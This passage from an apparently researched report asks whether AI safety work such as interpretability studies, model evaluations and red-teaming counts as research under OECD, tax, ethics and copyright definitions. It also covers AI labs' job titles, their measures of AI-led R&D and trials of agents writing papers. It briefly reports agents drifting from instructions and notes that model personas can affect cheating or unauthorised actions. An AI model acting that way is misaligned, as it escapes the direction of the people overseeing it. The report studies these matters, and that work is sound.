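4. Systematic. Someone plans and budgets for the work and keeps records of both the process and the outcome.
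5. Transferable or reproducible. Other researchers could use the result and repeat it. Failed hypotheses count, and a firm may keep its results secret if it records them for its own researchers.

The OECD excludes routine tests from R&D, even when R&D staff carry them out. It counts a special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug and investigation of a new way to measure temperature as R&D, but not a blood test at a medical check-up or a daily temperature reading. For laboratories that check products against standards, it excludes "standard testing and benchmarking" but includes the time that staff spend devising new or substantially better tests.

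To count as R&D, a software project must also depend on a scientific or technological advance for its completion and aim to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty systematically. Creating an original security technique qualifies, but using standard methods of security verification does not.

A statistician who applied the five criteria to the invented cases could reasonably reach these verdicts:

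| Criterion | Circuit study | Pre-release evaluation | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Yes, if nobody has described the circuit | Yes for new tests, doubtful for a score on old ones | Doubtful |
| Creative | Yes | Only if the group devises tests | No |
| Uncertain | Yes | Only if the group devises tests | Doubtful |
| Systematic | Yes, with a plan and records | Yes | Yes |
| Transferable | Yes, once the pair write it up | Yes, even if confidential | Yes, through the log |

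The circuit study passes most easily. It would count even if the pair found no circuit. A team of two is large enough if one of them is a researcher. The OECD asks how generally applicable the findings are, but it accepts publication in the scientific literature as one way of showing this. It doesn't require the pair to find the same circuit in a second model.

Whether the evaluation qualifies depends almost entirely on whether the group wrote the tasks. A group that has to work out how to measure an ability nobody has measured well faces the kind of uncertainty the OECD has in mind. Not knowing a model's score before running the tests isn't enough, since nobody knows the result of a blood test in advance either. Secrecy doesn't count against the group here, though it could keep the same group out of NeurIPS.

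The red-team exercise is clearly systematic, because it has a plan, a fixed length and a log of 400 attempts. But the testers use no new method, and a project must meet every criterion, so the exercise fails even if finding faults that are new to the company counts as novelty. A new way of searching for faults could qualify as an original security technique.

### Testing inside a larger project

All of this assumes that the exercise stands alone. In February 2025 the OECD released a draft annex to the manual, the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), which covers machine learning projects too. The OECD has also published the guidance as a technical paper. The draft gives firms three questions to ask about software work:

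1. Is the overall project R&D?
2. Is the software work necessary for it?
3. Is the work only for that project?

If the answer to all three is yes, the cost counts as R&D even if the work is routine on its own. Suppose a developer invents a training method that might make its chatbot harder to manipulate, and hires the ten testers to find out whether it works. Their 400 attempts are then part of an R&D project. The same attempts would be ordinary testing if the developer hired the testers to reassure a large customer. If it hired them for both reasons, it should split the cost between R&D and ordinary testing.

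The draft goes through the stages of a machine learning project. It defines evaluation as the stage at which the developer decides whether a model is ready for production. Whether evaluation counts as R&D depends on whether the R&D project needs it and what kind of uncertainty it resolves. The OECD compares this stage to phase 3 drug trials, which take place before a regulator allows manufacture. The manual treats the first three phases of drug trials as R&D by convention, and later trials only if they bring a further advance. The draft does not extend this convention to AI evaluation. Its strongest presumption against R&D status applies to monitoring and maintenance after release.

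Practitioners may call the design and training of models "research", but according to the draft it will in most cases be experimental development at best, unless there is a separate project devoted to studying the features of models. A circuit study is such a project. A statistician following this guidance might therefore accept interpretability as research more readily than much of model building.

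Under the guidance, two organisations can also classify the same work differently. If an outside group's evaluation meets the five criteria, the group reports it as its own R&D. If it doesn't, but the developer needs it for an R&D project, the developer counts the fee as R&D spending and the group reports no R&D for that work.

The answer may also change over time. The OECD warns that automation could make the usual steps of a machine learning project routine, which would raise doubts about whether they belong in R&D figures. The library cataloguers Abbott describes lost their specialised task in a similar way once they had codified it.

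Statisticians depend on firms to apply the criteria honestly, and some firms refuse to separate research from other work. Amazon told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that any division between its research costs and other development costs would be "imprecise". The OECD worries that firms may increasingly report all technology work as R&D, or not respond to surveys. National totals are therefore weak evidence of how much safety testing counts as research, even if every country adopts the same definition.

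### Philosophy and the choice of field

The OECD accepts conceptual work more readily than arXiv does. It counts research in the humanities, including philosophy, if it meets the criteria. Because the criteria are hard to apply there, the OECD also recommends considering where the work takes place, and potentially excluding philosophy done outside recognised research institutions. A university philosopher who analyses what it would take for a model to deceive someone is therefore probably doing R&D, while an independent writer who posts the same argument on a forum may not be. arXiv's peer-review rule does not distinguish between the two.

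The OECD's classification of fields has no entry for machine learning. It puts computer and information sciences among the natural sciences, psychology among the social sciences and philosophy among the humanities. Statisticians classify a project by its subject matter, looking at the knowledge it draws on, what it studies, its methods and its area of application. The circuit study would almost certainly go under computer science. An evaluation of the kind that Wallach and colleagues recommend studies a computer system with a social scientist's methods, so a statistician could defend putting it under computer science or social science. The choice doesn't affect R&D totals, which include both fields.

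### The British tax test

Tax authorities use definitions similar to Frascati's, but they have to defend each decision against a taxpayer with money at stake. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, issued guidance on software in 2016, which the OECD summarises in its draft annex. A firm must identify the advance in science or technology that it seeks and measure it against the current state of comparable software. It must also identify a scientific or technological uncertainty, one sign of which is that computer scientists are publishing papers on the same problem at the time. By that standard, a developer trying to make a chatbot reliably resist jailbreaks could easily identify an uncertainty.

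HMRC counts testing as part of an R&D project if the results are meant to feed back into development. It doesn't count testing done merely to confirm that the product works once the firm has resolved the technological uncertainties. Security tests must also do more than confirm performance, and should help to assess a clear hypothesis.

Suppose 12 of the 400 attempts succeed. If the developer's engineers don't know how to stop that type of attack and use the 12 transcripts to develop a defence, the exercise has a fair claim to count as research, but it probably has no such claim if they just add a phrase to an existing filter. The testers might not know whether it counts, because that depends on what other people do with their log.

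Australia's tax incentive also rewards experiments with an uncertain result. In the government's hypothetical example, which the OECD retells, a company trains a model to predict soil moisture from satellite images. Experts could not have known in advance which combination of variables would work, so the company may register the training and testing as "core" R&D. Work done mainly to support those experiments can qualify as "supporting" R&D. The company has to record its decisions as it makes them. A red team seeking the incentive would benefit from writing down its hypothesis before its first attempt.

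### The American tax credit

The US Internal Revenue Code defines "qualified research" in its section *Credit for increasing research activities*. The research must aim to discover technological information, and the firm must intend to use that information to develop a new or improved "business component", such as a product, process or software. Substantially all of the activities must be part of a process of experimentation. The costs must also fall under a separate section of the code on research expenditure.

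If the two people with the circuit study work at a university and have no product in mind, they have no business component, so their study earns no tax credit even though it is the work that best fits the Frascati criteria. A company that hoped to use the circuit to improve its model could claim the credit.

The American test does, however, set a much lower standard of novelty than the OECD's or HMRC's. The Treasury rule, *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years* (eCFR), does not require a firm to seek knowledge beyond what skilled professionals commonly know. The firm only needs to be uncertain whether it can develop the component, how to do so, or what the right design is. It may therefore claim for finding out something its competitors already know.

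The American rule is stricter about testing. The Internal Revenue Code excludes "routine or ordinary testing or inspection for quality control", along with routine data collection and any research after commercial production has begun. The IRS, the federal tax agency, notes that the rules on research expenditure also exclude ordinary quality-control testing. The website PolicyRisk, summarising a later release of the code, still lists routine quality testing among the exclusions.

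The Treasury uses examples to distinguish routine testing from qualified research. In one, a manufacturer wants to spray its blue widgets green, and the maker of its spraying machines tells it which nozzle to buy. The manufacturer's tests to make sure the nozzles work as specified are routine, because the supplier has already removed the uncertainty. In another, a company needs software to spread work across a cluster of servers, but existing algorithms cannot cope with its unpredictable traffic. Designing several new algorithms and testing them systematically counts as qualified research.

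A red-team exercise could be like either case. Suppose a developer has two new defences and does not know which design is better. The testers make 200 attempts against each, and the developer builds the one that holds up better. The testers have helped to evaluate alternatives, which is the core of a process of experimentation. If they instead make 400 attempts against the finished chatbot to check that its defences work as intended, the exercise is like the nozzle testing. Once the chatbot is ready for sale, the eCFR text also excludes "debugging flaws".

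The money involved is modest for one exercise. Under the simplified version of the credit, a firm gets 14% of the amount by which its qualified research expenses exceed half of their average over the previous three years. Suppose the firm is already above that threshold, and its ten testers cost $50,000 in wages. If the exercise qualifies, it adds $7,000 to that year's credit. If the firm pays an outside red team the same amount, only 65% of the fee normally counts, so the exercise adds

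0.14 × 0.65 × $50,000 = $4,550.

The outside team can't claim for the same work to the extent that its client pays for it, because the code excludes funded research, including research funded by grants.

Routine testing can't easily qualify for the credit as part of a larger project, as it can under the OECD's guidance. "Substantially all" means at least 80% of the research activities on a component, usually measured by cost. If a developer spends 85% of its budget for a new safety system on comparing alternatives, the remaining 15% can also qualify unless an exclusion applies. Routine quality-control testing is excluded, even when the rest of the project qualifies.

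The code also excludes research in the social sciences, arts and humanities. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, an insurer studies how price and tax affect demand for a new policy, how interest rates may move and how long customers may live. The Treasury classes all of this as social science. To qualify, experimentation must rely on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science. A company would therefore take a risk if its tax return repeated Wallach and colleagues' case for evaluation as social science. It would do better to stress the computer science, which would be boundary-work of the kind Gieryn described.

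Tax officials did much to draw these lines. The IRS's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2004) announced final rules on what counts as qualified research, in response to changes Congress made in 1986. Neither the rules nor the 1986 changes were written with AI in mind, so a developer now has to argue by analogy from examples about paint nozzles and server software.

### Research on people

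The Common Rule, the US ethics regulation that protects people who take part in research that federal agencies conduct or support, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition expressly includes testing and evaluation, so calling a project "testing" does not exclude it, though that label may exclude it under tax rules. Whether a project counts depends on its purpose, so a red-team exercise probably counts if the team designs it to learn how chatbots in general fail, but it does not count if the team designs it only to repair one chatbot.

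The rule's protections apply only if the research also has human subjects. These are, roughly, living people about whom the investigator obtains information by interacting with them or from identifiable private records. The circuit study has none, and neither does the evaluation unless, for instance, the group times people on the 100 tasks for comparison. The red-team exercise has human testers, but its log is mainly about the chatbot. The testers would be human subjects if the organisers compared the security specialists among them with the rest, as they might for a NeurIPS paper.

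A federally funded team could therefore do research under the Common Rule without needing the kind of ethics approval that NeurIPS reviewers want for a red-teaming paper.

### Good faith instead of novelty

US copyright law forbids people to get round technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software, but there is an exemption for good-faith security research. The Librarian of Congress can grant such exemptions every three years, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. To qualify, a person must access a program solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in an environment designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety.

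That definition does not require a new method or a finding that holds beyond one product, so testers using old techniques can be good-faith security researchers even if their work fails the Frascati test. The US Department of Justice adopted nearly the same definition in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal anti-hacking law for such research. The policy does not stop companies from suing testers or closing their accounts.

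The word "security" may not cover all the flaws that AI red-teamers look for. A tester who gets a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance has clearly found a security flaw, but one who gets it to produce racist text may not have. In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for an exemption for generative AI research that would cover problems like bias. The Librarian refused it in October. The Copyright Office had concluded that an exemption would not solve the researchers' difficulties, because they came from companies' control over their online platforms and not from the ban on getting round technical measures.

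The office refused the exemption without finding that red-teaming isn't research. If the office was right, a tester who loses her account for breaking the terms of service needs a promise from the company more than an exemption from copyright law. A group led by Shayne Longpre had proposed such a promise in March 2024. AI developers would agree not to sue good-faith testers (a "legal safe harbour") or suspend their accounts (a "technical safe harbour"). This protection would depend heavily on who decides whether a tester acted in good faith, because a company would have a conflict of interest in judging people who are trying to expose its product's flaws.

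### What funders ask for

Funders choose projects before anyone has done the work, so they judge a plan. The US National Science Foundation asks outside experts to assess each proposal's potential to advance knowledge, which it calls intellectual merit, and its potential to benefit society. A proposal to spend five days attacking one chatbot with known techniques could benefit society but would look weak on intellectual merit.

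Funders that specialise in AI safety tend to name the problems they want people to work on. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with a research agenda that covered interpretability, the design of benchmarks and evaluations, and empirical work on monitoring and red-teaming. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked for technical safety proposals in 21 areas, including jailbreaks, tests of measures for controlling untrustworthy models, and benchmarks for interpretability tools. Applicants to either funder had little need to argue that such subjects belong to machine learning. They still had to propose a study, and a contract to red-team one company's product would have been an unusual submission.

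The OECD reports that in some countries, a research funding agency or another accredited body first confirms that a project counts as R&D for tax purposes, and the tax office then checks the amounts. In the US, however, work paid for by a grant is ineligible for the research tax credit.

### Outside auditors

Lawmakers have also begun to treat evaluation as an occupation. Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 both concern outside auditors of AI systems. The 2025 draft of the California bill would require auditors to enrol with a state agency. In Abbott's terms, the state is recognising a claim to jurisdiction. Unlike a conference, it could give evaluators clients who have to hire them.

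Auditing against a fixed standard would do little for auditors' standing as researchers. The OECD excludes routine compliance with inspections, standards and regulations from R&D. It counts a prototype that engineers use to test a risky idea, but not one that a firm builds to get a legal certificate. Both rules exclude an audit against a fixed standard. A better standard is likely to make the audit more routine, because two competent auditors should then reach the same result. HMRC would probably call such an audit confirmatory, and the US research tax credit would exclude it as quality control if it was routine.

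The field does not yet fit that description. An auditor who has to report whether a model is dangerous will often find, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, that the result depends on a choice no standard has settled. She might have to devise a test before she could apply one, and that work could meet all five Frascati criteria. The OECD's advice to testing laboratories also applies to her firm, so the firm should separate the hours its staff spend devising new methods from the hours they spend on standard tests, and report only the former as R&D.

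## How employers sort the work into research and engineering

An employer can avoid this sorting by giving all its technical staff the same title. Anthropic told applicants on an older careers page, *Join the team*, that its research and engineering hires all shared the title "Member of Technical Staff". OpenAI uses the title too. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in 2023 that the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", according to *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*, a Business Insider article that 1001rss reposted.

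Anthropic told engineers that they would have as much influence on its direction as anyone else, citing as evidence that all its papers had engineers as authors, often as first authors. If Abbott is right that the elite of a profession keeps its distance from practical work, a shared title makes the elite harder to identify. The title is also a poor guide to seniority, since Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, moved from being Anthropic's chief product officer to its technical staff.

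### What the advertisements ask for

Anthropic also separates research from engineering when it recruits. In July 2026, job boards listed both a *Research Scientist, Interpretability* and a *Research Engineer, Interpretability* at the company. Both advertisements open with the same description of the team's aim, to reverse-engineer how trained models work. In a 2024 version of the engineer's advertisement, the duties ranged from making the computer cluster more reliable to "running and designing scientific experiments". That engineer would spend part of the week doing research by this report's working definitions.

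A more recent Anthropic careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, similarly says that engineers do lots of research and researchers do lots of engineering. It still advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews. The older page explained that applicants' experience fell into two distinct clusters and that Anthropic had designed its interviews accordingly. Anthropic therefore sorts applicants at the interview, regardless of the title it later gives them.

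Pay may indicate rank. The figures below come from Anthropic's advertisements for a research engineer in interpretability, an alignment post, a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and a post that involves some interpretability.

| Post | What the advertisement describes | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Research Engineer, Interpretability (June 2026) | Reverse-engineering trained models | $315,000–560,000 |
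| Alignment, engineer or scientist (January 2026) | Some familiarity with safety research; published papers an advantage | $315,000–340,000 |
| Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science (March 2026) | Building and running experiments to understand and steer powerful AI systems | $350,000–500,000 |
| Post involving some interpretability | Experience of exploratory research, or of scaling up infrastructure, an advantage | $340,000–425,000 |

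These ranges overlap too much to suggest that Anthropic pays scientists more than engineers, and it does not separate the two for alignment work. It also does not require a research record. In the January post, papers are only an advantage, and the minimum education is a bachelor's degree. About half of Anthropic's technical staff have doctorates, and about half had no machine learning experience before joining.

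Red-teaming jobs can also have research titles. Anthropic's list of openings from April 2026, *Join our team*, includes a "Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team" and a "Software Engineer, Safeguards". Someone who thinks of red-teaming as testing might expect it to come under the second title.

Another advertisement, from Anthropic, comes closer to separating the two kinds of work. The company wanted someone with research experience to turn researchers' ambiguous requirements into "well-scoped engineering projects". By this description, engineering begins once somebody has defined the problem, but the engineer helps to define it, so her job includes both kinds of work. Similarly, in August 2026 Anthropic told applicants for an infrastructure post on its interpretability team that they would help to define a new project as well as carry it out.

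Advertisements show what an employer asks for, not whom it hires or promotes. A company can say degrees don't matter and still hire mostly people with doctorates. It also has a reason to tell engineers they will have influence, since it wants them to apply. Records of promotions, or of whose experiments get computing time, would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them. These advertisements also all come from one company, whose practices may not be typical.

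### Who decides what the public sees

A research job title does not give its holder the right to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic went further with METR's November 2026 study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and also interviewed staff. It complained that Anthropic's redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, but that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially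 sensitive and could help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

There are both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy here, so an outsider can't tell how much each counted. According to Globaia's summary, METR thought the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. This secrecy would be a bigger obstacle at NeurIPS than under the Frascati criteria.

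In *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how its staff use AI systems, OpenAI says governments should require AI companies to track publicly how close they are to AI that can improve itself. It plans to keep publishing such information voluntarily, while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". That leaves the company to decide where the balance lies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give an example of selective disclosure. At a launch event in July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but the 81-page system card, OpenAI's formal report on the model, does not mention this.

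These cases show that companies restrict what others can read, but not how often they stop their own employees from publishing. Counting missing papers would not show this frequency either, since some researchers choose to avoid peer review.

### Definitions written to measure automation

OpenAI and Anthropic both had to be more explicit about what research involves when they tried to measure how much of it AI systems were doing. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Over the previous six months, they had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four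 to eight hours.

OpenAI calls anyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The research process it describes includes designing improvements, writing evaluations, catching unsafe or misaligned behaviour during training, and adding successful improvements to a main training run. Some safety work therefore counts as research, but as a step towards a better model. OpenAI does not list interpretability as a step, although it adds that an automated researcher could also work on safety or alignment.

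Both companies drew on Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt to list the tasks that go into building frontier models. Epoch AI groups more than sixty tasks under six headings: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by these headings and found that high-level planning made up only a tiny share. Epoch AI also rates how far AI has automated each task, on a scale it calls quite subjective:

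| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close human direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

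Anthropic applied this scale to internal records, including Slack messages, to produce its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at level 4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached level 5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

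Anthropic counts safety as part of research and development when it measures computing power. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D, and about 12% of the computing power for the R&D that AI itself was carrying out. Raj notes in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic warned that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of people's time but little computing power. The 6% figure also lacks outside confirmation. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides computing power between capabilities and safety, but Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusions.

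"R&D" has a much wider meaning here than it does for statisticians. Epoch AI's list includes keeping a finished product's servers stable, whereas the OECD's draft guidance presumes that monitoring and maintenance after release are not R&D. Epoch AI lists tasks that a frontier laboratory needs done, whether or not they produce new knowledge. If Anthropic's index covers a similar range of tasks, Claude could lead 26% of the work but a much smaller share of the research.

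### Agents that did the engineering

Kirgis and colleagues tested the more demanding kind of research directly. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

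The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a paper partly by the UK AI Security Institute, was whether researchers could break down a language model's "personas", or stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits, and measure and control these by changing the model's parameters. The motive was partly safety, because personas can affect how readily a model cheats or takes unauthorised actions. The other question was how to warn users when a model for tabular data had become less accurate on new data, without raising an alarm when the data had changed harmlessly.

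Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to patch one bug in the software that ran the agents. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer prose. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

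The authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The alarm agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. One grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents relied heavily on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

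The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human graders. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents needed to rethink the study, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to poor judgment about what is worth publishing, uncreative responses to design flaws, reluctance to abandon a dead end, poor awareness of time and money, and a tendency to drift from instructions.

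They repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol found a dataset with real changes in it, which was an improvement, but it still made no novel contribution. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

The agents' failures are only a rough guide to where engineering ends. The agents could build and run an experiment, but could not tell whether it was the right one or when to start again. This fits Anthropic's advertisement for someone to turn ambiguous requirements into definite projects, and OpenAI's restriction of its "intern" to well-defined tasks. However, the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas, so they could do some of what people usually call research. Some of their failures also had little to do with research. Both papers broke the NeurIPS page limit, which would have been enough to get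 them rejected without review, and a good engineer would have managed the budget better and thought harder about the test data.

The graders were judging whether the research was good enough for a leading conference, so a rejection doesn't mean that the work wasn't research. The agents pursued open questions, kept records and reported negative results. If two people had done the same, a statistician applying the Frascati criteria would probably have counted the projects as R&D, because work can meet those criteria even when its hypotheses fail.

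Two cases are also very few. An agent that could answer half of all such questions well would still fail both of two randomly chosen questions a quarter of the time, if its successes were independent. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, co-authored the original alarm paper. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

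METR's November study provides newer evidence from inside a laboratory, and for now it supports the same conclusion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Much of the acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant while staying in control. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. If so, tasks that now seem to need a researcher's judgment could become routine.

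### The three invented cases inside a company

At Anthropic, the two people doing the circuit study could be scientists, engineers or one of each. OpenAI would call both researchers if they worked in its research organisation. An agent could probably switch off the components and record the results, because that is a well-defined task. The pair would still have to choose a behaviour worth explaining and decide whether one model was enough, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents made these sorts of decisions badly.

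An outside group employs the staff who carry out the pre-release evaluation, so the developer has no say in their job titles. It may have a say in their report, though. Like METR, the staff could be free to reach any conclusion but unable to publish the evidence for it. If the developer's own staff did the work, OpenAI's description would cover writing the 100 tasks. Epoch AI would put running the tasks under a separate heading from designing or building them, but both headings would count as AI R&D.

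In the red-team exercise, a "Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team" might choose the target and study the log afterwards. Spending five days on known techniques would not make the ten testers research scientists. Their work might still count as part of research if the chatbot's model were being trained at the time, because OpenAI includes catching unsafe behaviour at that stage in research. The case for counting the same 400 attempts would be weaker if the product were finished, much as it would be under the OECD's rule for testing inside a larger project.

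## What publication and peer-review records show

Submissions to the track that NeurIPS created for benchmark papers in 2021 doubled from 987 in 2023 to 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). In 2024 the track received 1,820 submissions and accepted 25.3% of them, or about 460 papers. The main track has grown more slowly, from 9,467 submissions in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

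An acceptance is better evidence than a call for papers that a venue treats a kind of work as research, because reviewers and chairs have read a particular paper and agreed to publish it. By that measure, NeurIPS now treats building benchmarks as machine learning research, though it has accepted fewer papers that study evaluation itself. NeurIPS reports that 84% of the papers accepted to its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2025 introduced a new dataset as part of a benchmark or evaluation. The other 16% covers all remaining work, including audits of existing benchmarks.

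### Acceptance rates by track

In 2024, the main track accepted 25.8% of its submissions, and the Datasets and Benchmarks track accepted 25.3%. With 1,820 submissions, the benchmark track's rate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the difference could easily be chance.

The track's chairs describe the similar rate as a first step in bringing their standards into line with the main track's. If they were aiming for similar rates, the match reflects their policy and is weak evidence that reviewers valued a good benchmark as highly as a good algorithm.

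Review scores are also hard to compare between tracks. The chairs noticed that reviewers gave dataset papers higher scores than main-track papers would likely get, and that the scores were closer together. They suggest this is because a dataset is seldom "technically incorrect" in the way a proof or an algorithm can be, and because its value is partly a matter of taste, since a dataset for a small research area may be worth as much as one for a popular problem. They therefore asked senior area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, to rank the papers in their group and to justify in detail any that scored below the track's average of 4.25.

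| Venue | Submissions | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks, 2024 | 1,820 | about 460 | 25.3% |
| NeurIPS main track, 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 496 | 40 | 8% |
| NeurIPS workshop proposals, 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |
| ICLR, 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |

Engelhardt and Gorman, in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, reported 657 submissions. Withdrawals and initial checks reduced these to 496, of which NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40, or 8%. The chairs deliberately kept the number small to give each accepted author more attention. They acknowledged rejecting papers with high scores and recommended that future tracks aim for a higher rate. Some papers of high technical merit also did not suit the track because they needed specialised expertise or concentrated on implementation. The 8% rate therefore does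 not mean that the chairs thought the other 456 papers were poor research, or not research at all.

The low rate still matters to people who do conceptual work on AI safety, because arXiv now accepts computer science position papers only after peer review.

In 2026 the NeurIPS position track received 969 submissions, 47% more than the year before. NeurIPS ran them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, and 273 got the maximum score. That score means Pangram flagged every passage it checked, not that AI wrote every word. Without those papers the total would be 696. Some 2025 submissions may also have been papers that would get the maximum score, but the rise is still only weak evidence that more people are doing conceptual research.

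### Why a gap need not mean bias

An acceptance rate for interpretability papers alone would be more relevant than a rate for a whole track. ICLR asks authors to name a primary area, so an analyst could in principle calculate one, but would first have to decide which submissions to include in the total. ICLR (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 27.4% of all valid submissions, including 779 that the organisers rejected without a full review and 5,042 that authors withdrew. Among the 13,763 papers that got a decision, the rate is 38.9%. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, part of a website that compiles conference data, also counts withdrawn papers in the total.

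Counting withdrawn papers as submissions can reverse a comparison of acceptance rates between areas. Suppose interpretability and optimisation each get 100 submissions. Interpretability authors withdraw 40 papers after seeing the reviews, and the conference accepts 24 of the remaining 60. Optimisation authors withdraw 20, and the conference accepts 28 of the remaining 80. Interpretability has the lower acceptance rate if withdrawn papers count (24% against 28%) and the higher rate if they do not (40% against 35%).

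Even with an agreed method, two areas can have different acceptance rates when reviewers treat them identically. Suppose a conference accepts 40% of papers from experienced teams and 20% from newcomers, whatever the topic. If a fashionable area attracts 100 papers from experienced teams and 300 from newcomers, the conference accepts 100 of the 400, or 25%. If an older area attracts 300 from experienced teams and 100 from newcomers, it accepts 140, or 35%. Interpretability and language-model evaluation have both drawn many new people in a short time, so a gap like this would not be surprising.

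Organisers can also create a gap in acceptance rates by trying to be fair to smaller areas. According to NeurIPS (2026), the workshop chairs wanted a good balance among research areas, applications and theory, and some areas were more competitive because they drew more interest. If 60 groups propose workshops on language models and 20 propose workshops on theory, and the chairs accept ten of each, the acceptance rates are 17% and 50%. A safety researcher whose proposal was rejected might suspect prejudice against safety when the cause was the number of other safety proposals.

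Red-teaming papers could have an average acceptance rate even if reviewers hold them to a higher standard, because their writers may expect a hostile reception and submit only their best work.

New areas could plausibly get worse treatment without anybody intending it, because too few reviewers know them well. The 2025 programme chairs at NeurIPS wrote that the range of topics keeps widening, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle with some subjects while the community of experts is still forming. They also had to recruit more first-time area chairs, who supervise the review of individual papers. The Datasets and Benchmarks chairs reported a similar shortage, since each of their papers needs one expert on data and another on the field the data comes from. A reviewer who doesn't know the area might reject a good circuit study because she cannot see why it matters, or accept a bad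 one because she misses its flaws. The chairs describe the resulting errors as noise, and they would amount to bias only if they tended to go one way.

Lack of space is another possible explanation for rejections. The programme chairs say it had little effect in 2025, because they accepted comfortably fewer main-track papers than the venue could hold. But *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience* (2025), a personal blog post by one area chair, describes senior area chairs ranking papers and rejecting some that area chairs had recommended and that "did not seem to be bad at all". He concludes that the process is a zero-sum game. The programme chairs were better placed to know the venue's capacity, since he could see only what happened to his own papers. In both accounts, though, final decisions sometimes went against what reviewers or area chairs wanted. So even if interpretability papers got average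 scores, an analyst would still have to check that they had an average chance of acceptance at each score.

A randomised experiment would be more convincing than any of these comparisons. The organisers could give the same papers to two sets of reviewers, describing each paper as interpretability to one set and as a general study of deep learning to the other. If the first set gave lower scores, the label would have to be the reason.

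### What reviewers object to

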